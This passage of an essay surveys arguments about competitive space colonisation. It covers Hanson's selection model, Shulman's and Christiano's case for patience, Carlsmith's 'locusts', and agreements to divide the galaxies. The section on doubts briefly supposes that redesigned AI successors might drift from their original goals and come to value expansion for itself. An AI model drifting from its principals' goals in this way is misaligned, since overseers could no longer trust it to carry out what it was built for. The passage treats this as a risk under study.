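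When losses are this high, making seeds tougher helps a great deal. Suppose one plain seed in a trillion survives. If tougher construction halves the danger in each light year, one in a million survives, so a million tougher seeds would leave as many survivors as a trillion plain ones. Halving the danger again would reduce the number needed to a thousand.

Colonists who fall behind keep the preferences that drove their ancestors, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building a lasting civilization. Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists destroy whatever supports fast growth but leave resources that take too long to exploit, possibly including most starlight. Slower settlers with other aims might live on what is left. Hanson says he has not thought much about such later waves, but he notes that one moving at well under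 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have covered less than half its volume.

Hanson's model assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases and that technology has stopped improving. Colonists must be varied and independent enough to try different strategies, and the wave must have travelled far enough for selection among those strategies to take effect. The model also leaves out the expansion of the universe and differences in the resources needed to defend an oasis.

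### Waiting until the race is over

Assadi credits the main reply to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who elaborated on it in 2013. The reply is that people who want music or happiness can put everything into expansion during the race, as their rivals do, and pursue their own aims once they are safe.

Suppose one group uses a tenth of each oasis for concerts and therefore launches only 90 per cent as many seeds as its rivals. After 100 generations it has fewer than three descendants for every 100,000 of theirs. If it had put off all its concerts until the end, it would have had as many descendants as they did. Selection works against groups that divert resources from expansion early, whatever they use them for, so it favours patience more than any particular value.

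Carrying instructions for later concerts should barely slow a probe. A probe that can build an industry from raw materials already has to carry an AI system and a huge library of designs and star maps. Shulman suggests that the instructions might add a billionth to this data and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

Even a small handicap can matter, however, if the race is long enough. Suppose two civilizations start a distance d apart, and one is slower by a fraction ε. In the direction away from its rival, the slower one still arrives first at any distance x for which

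εx < d

If two groups start 10 light years apart and the farthest reachable galaxies are 10 billion light years away, the slower one keeps the galaxies on its own side as long as its speed handicap is below one in a billion. Shulman's figure of one in a trillion is well below that limit. But with a handicap of one in a thousand, the slower group would be overtaken after only 10,000 light years, before it had left the galaxy. Patient groups therefore have to match the fastest group's speed almost exactly, or start well ahead of it.

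The expansion of space puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race for them has an end. In an endless universe, any handicap would eventually be fatal. In ours, there is no reason to burn a galaxy for extra speed once there is nowhere left to go. The outermost fifth of the reachable distance contains about half the reachable volume, so even if everyone burned every galaxy closer than that, roughly half would be left for other purposes.

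### How much the next wave costs

Expansion may not require burning galaxies. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that one solar system could send probes to every galaxy within reach. They proposed taking apart Mercury, which has about a six-millionth of the Sun's mass, to build solar collectors, and using about six hours of the Sun's output for the launches. On Ord's figure for the Milky Way's power, its stars give off that much energy in 0.2 microseconds.

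Their probes are very light, but there would be enough energy to launch much heavier ones too. Accelerating 100 billion probes of 1,000 tonnes each to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take about 5.5 × 10³⁴ joules, ignoring losses. The Sun emits that much energy in four and a half years, and the galaxy emits it in just over a thousandth of a second.

A rival could use the rest of its galaxy to go faster, but it can't exceed the speed of light. Bringing the same 100 billion probes to within a billionth of light speed would take about five seconds of the galaxy's output. By the calculation above, that is close enough to keep one's own side of the race, so launch energy is unlikely to force anyone to use up a galaxy. The main demands on resources are surviving collisions with dust and stopping at the destination, and nobody knows how steeply these rise. If a probe's chance of survival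 keeps improving as its owner uses more resources, Hanson's wildfire is still possible.

Direct flights would also weaken selection. If every probe sets out from the Solar System, even the farthest galaxy is only one generation away. If probes stop to reproduce every 10 million light years, there are about 1,000 generations. A variant with 1 per cent more surviving offspring per generation would then multiply about 21,000 times as much as the others. Shulman expects digital error correction to make such variants rare. He also doubts that many people would pay for a huge launch of machines that only copy themselves. Backers would probably want something in return, such as scientific information or protection from aliens.

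If Shulman is right, who launches the first wave matters more than how it evolves afterwards.

### Doubts about so much patience

Assadi cites the essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) as more sceptical. Tomasik asks whether selection would favour altruism, and there are several reasons to fear that it would work against it.

Error correction preserves a file, but a group that wants to keep up may have to replace its AI systems with smarter ones many times. Because the new systems are redesigned rather than copied, comparing them with the originals can't show whether they still have the same goals. The danger is greatest before technology stops improving, when the groups are preparing to leave.

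A group might also never decide that it was time to stop expanding and enjoy life. Stopping would involve some risk as long as one armed rival remained, and minds that had spent a billion years expanding might have come to value expansion for itself. Hanson told Shulman that the strategy could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. A programmed probe may have more of both than a person, but people have to decide to program it that way, and Assadi is unsure whether they would give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future.

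Patience is less useful if holdings never become easy to defend. A group that had to keep spending nearly everything on weapons would have won the race without being free to do anything else.

### When copying a rival does not work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* distinguishes whether humans can compete from whether good values can, two questions people often confuse. He thinks humans can't, because AI will eventually do almost all work better, but good values might still be able to. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. AI systems could likewise compete on behalf of people who would lose if they competed themselves.

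Carlsmith distinguishes waste that everyone regrets from a disadvantage that comes from what someone values. An arms race is an example of the first, since both sides would rather save the money and could in principle agree to stop. He complains that *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate the two problems clearly enough.

Shulman's reply relies on what Christiano later called the "strategy-stealing assumption", that people with good values can copy whatever a rival does and so have no built-in disadvantage. The assumption is plausible if the rival wants to fill galaxies with paperclips, because both sides then want the galaxies intact and would like to avoid a wasteful race.

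It fails against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which value only growth and consumption. Locusts would burn a whole galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A rival that wants to live in the galaxy can keep up only by burning it too. The rival also can't persuade the locusts that both sides would gain by slowing down, because the locusts don't regard the burning as waste.

Carlsmith adds in the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition* that this puts the other side in a weak bargaining position. Suppose two groups would each win half the galaxies in a race, and each would have to burn half of what it won. If both want intact galaxies, each expects a quarter of the total from racing, so they can easily agree on equal shares. If one group is locusts, it expects half, because it enjoys what it burns. The other group would accept anything above a quarter, so the locusts could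 demand up to three quarters. If the locusts care about speed for its own sake, there may be no deal.

Copying can also fail against less extreme rivals. Some people won't lie or break promises, even to win. Others would refuse to spend a million years running an economy on its workers' suffering, whatever they planned to do afterwards. Those who want biological humans to survive have fragile bodies to protect, and those who care what their descendants value must spend resources to prevent drift. People who stop to think about where to send their probes may lose the race to someone less thoughtful.

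Carlsmith admits that he chose the rival to suit the argument. One can imagine values with some advantage over almost any others, but that doesn't mean anyone will ever hold them. He also grants that locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build good spaceships, and might be conscious. In the interview he regrets calling them locusts, because the name implies that they are pests and encourages everyone else to unite against them. Still, he thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, which worries him because an authority that could stop locusts from arising could also stop other new ways of life.

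A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of Carlsmith's talk is less worried, estimating that leaving locusts completely unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that space favours defence in most respects. The 20 per cent figure follows from this if good values lose nothing when space favours defence and everything when it doesn't.

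But defence would protect the locusts' galaxies too. If they reached half of all galaxies first, the expected loss would be 60 per cent of the value. The 20 per cent figure is therefore right only if locusts reach hardly any galaxies first, which is the point in dispute. It also leaves out vacuum decay, the runaway destruction of empty space. The commenter treats this separately and puts the chance that agents could trigger it at about 40 per cent. If that chance were independent of the 20 per cent risk, and someone were certain to trigger vacuum decay whenever it was possible, the expected loss would rise from 20 to 52 per cent.

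### Dividing space before anyone leaves

An agreement could remove the race. The parties would divide the reachable galaxies before settling them. Once each was established in its share, defence would keep the division in place and the agreement could lapse. Hanson (2008) allows for something like this when he says that our descendants' behaviour in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

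The terms would have to assign every galaxy worth reaching, including those nobody wanted yet, settle what happens to a share whose owner never arrives, and forbid launches into other people's shares. They would also have to cover the creation of new minds before departure, because a party that filled its territory with locusts would endanger its neighbours if their defences were weaker than expected. The parties would also have to amend or replace the Outer Space Treaty's ban on sovereignty claims.

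It would be best to sign the agreement early, while no one knows who would win. A group with an even chance of coming second would find equal shares attractive, but one already far ahead would not. Such a lead could open up quickly. If industry in space doubled every year, a company or country that started five years before the rest would have 32 times as much of it as its nearest rival. With collectors catching a thousandth of the Sun's light, it would have about 20 billion times the power humanity uses today. The first group to mine asteroids on a large scale would therefore be well placed to break the agreement. Since 2015, American law has allowed companies to own what they mine from asteroids.

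Much smaller groups could break it too. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours, not counting losses or the fuel for stopping. If the probe could copy itself on arrival, one launch might be enough to claim a galaxy. If the other parties noticed the launch a year late, even a laser beam would take 99 years to catch up with the probe, and they would have to know exactly where to aim it.

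So the agreement would have to control everyone capable of such a launch, which takes either a world government or very strong multilateral coordination. Strong defensive advantage would therefore still need one of the other two to get started, though for less time. If the parties could build the terms into every probe and check one another's work, the agreement might have to last only until the final launch. Otherwise, they would have to keep enforcing it until each settlement could defend itself, which would take at least 2.5 million years for Andromeda and billions for the farthest galaxies.

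That would turn a problem of enforcement into one of verification. Every party would have to be sure that the others' machines would turn away from galaxies that weren't theirs, and that the machines' successors would still do so several generations later. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith says that rational parties able to make permanent commitments would probably reach a grand bargain, but he is not sure such commitments are possible. The parties would have to sign while technology was still improving, when such commitments would be hardest to make.

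Some dangers would remain after the division. If vacuum decay is possible, anyone in any share could destroy the others, so the parties would need permanent inspection or another permanent way to make sure that no settlement ever tried to trigger it. The agreement also wouldn't bind an alien civilization, and if its colonists were already on their way, they could reach some of the galaxies while the parties were still negotiating.
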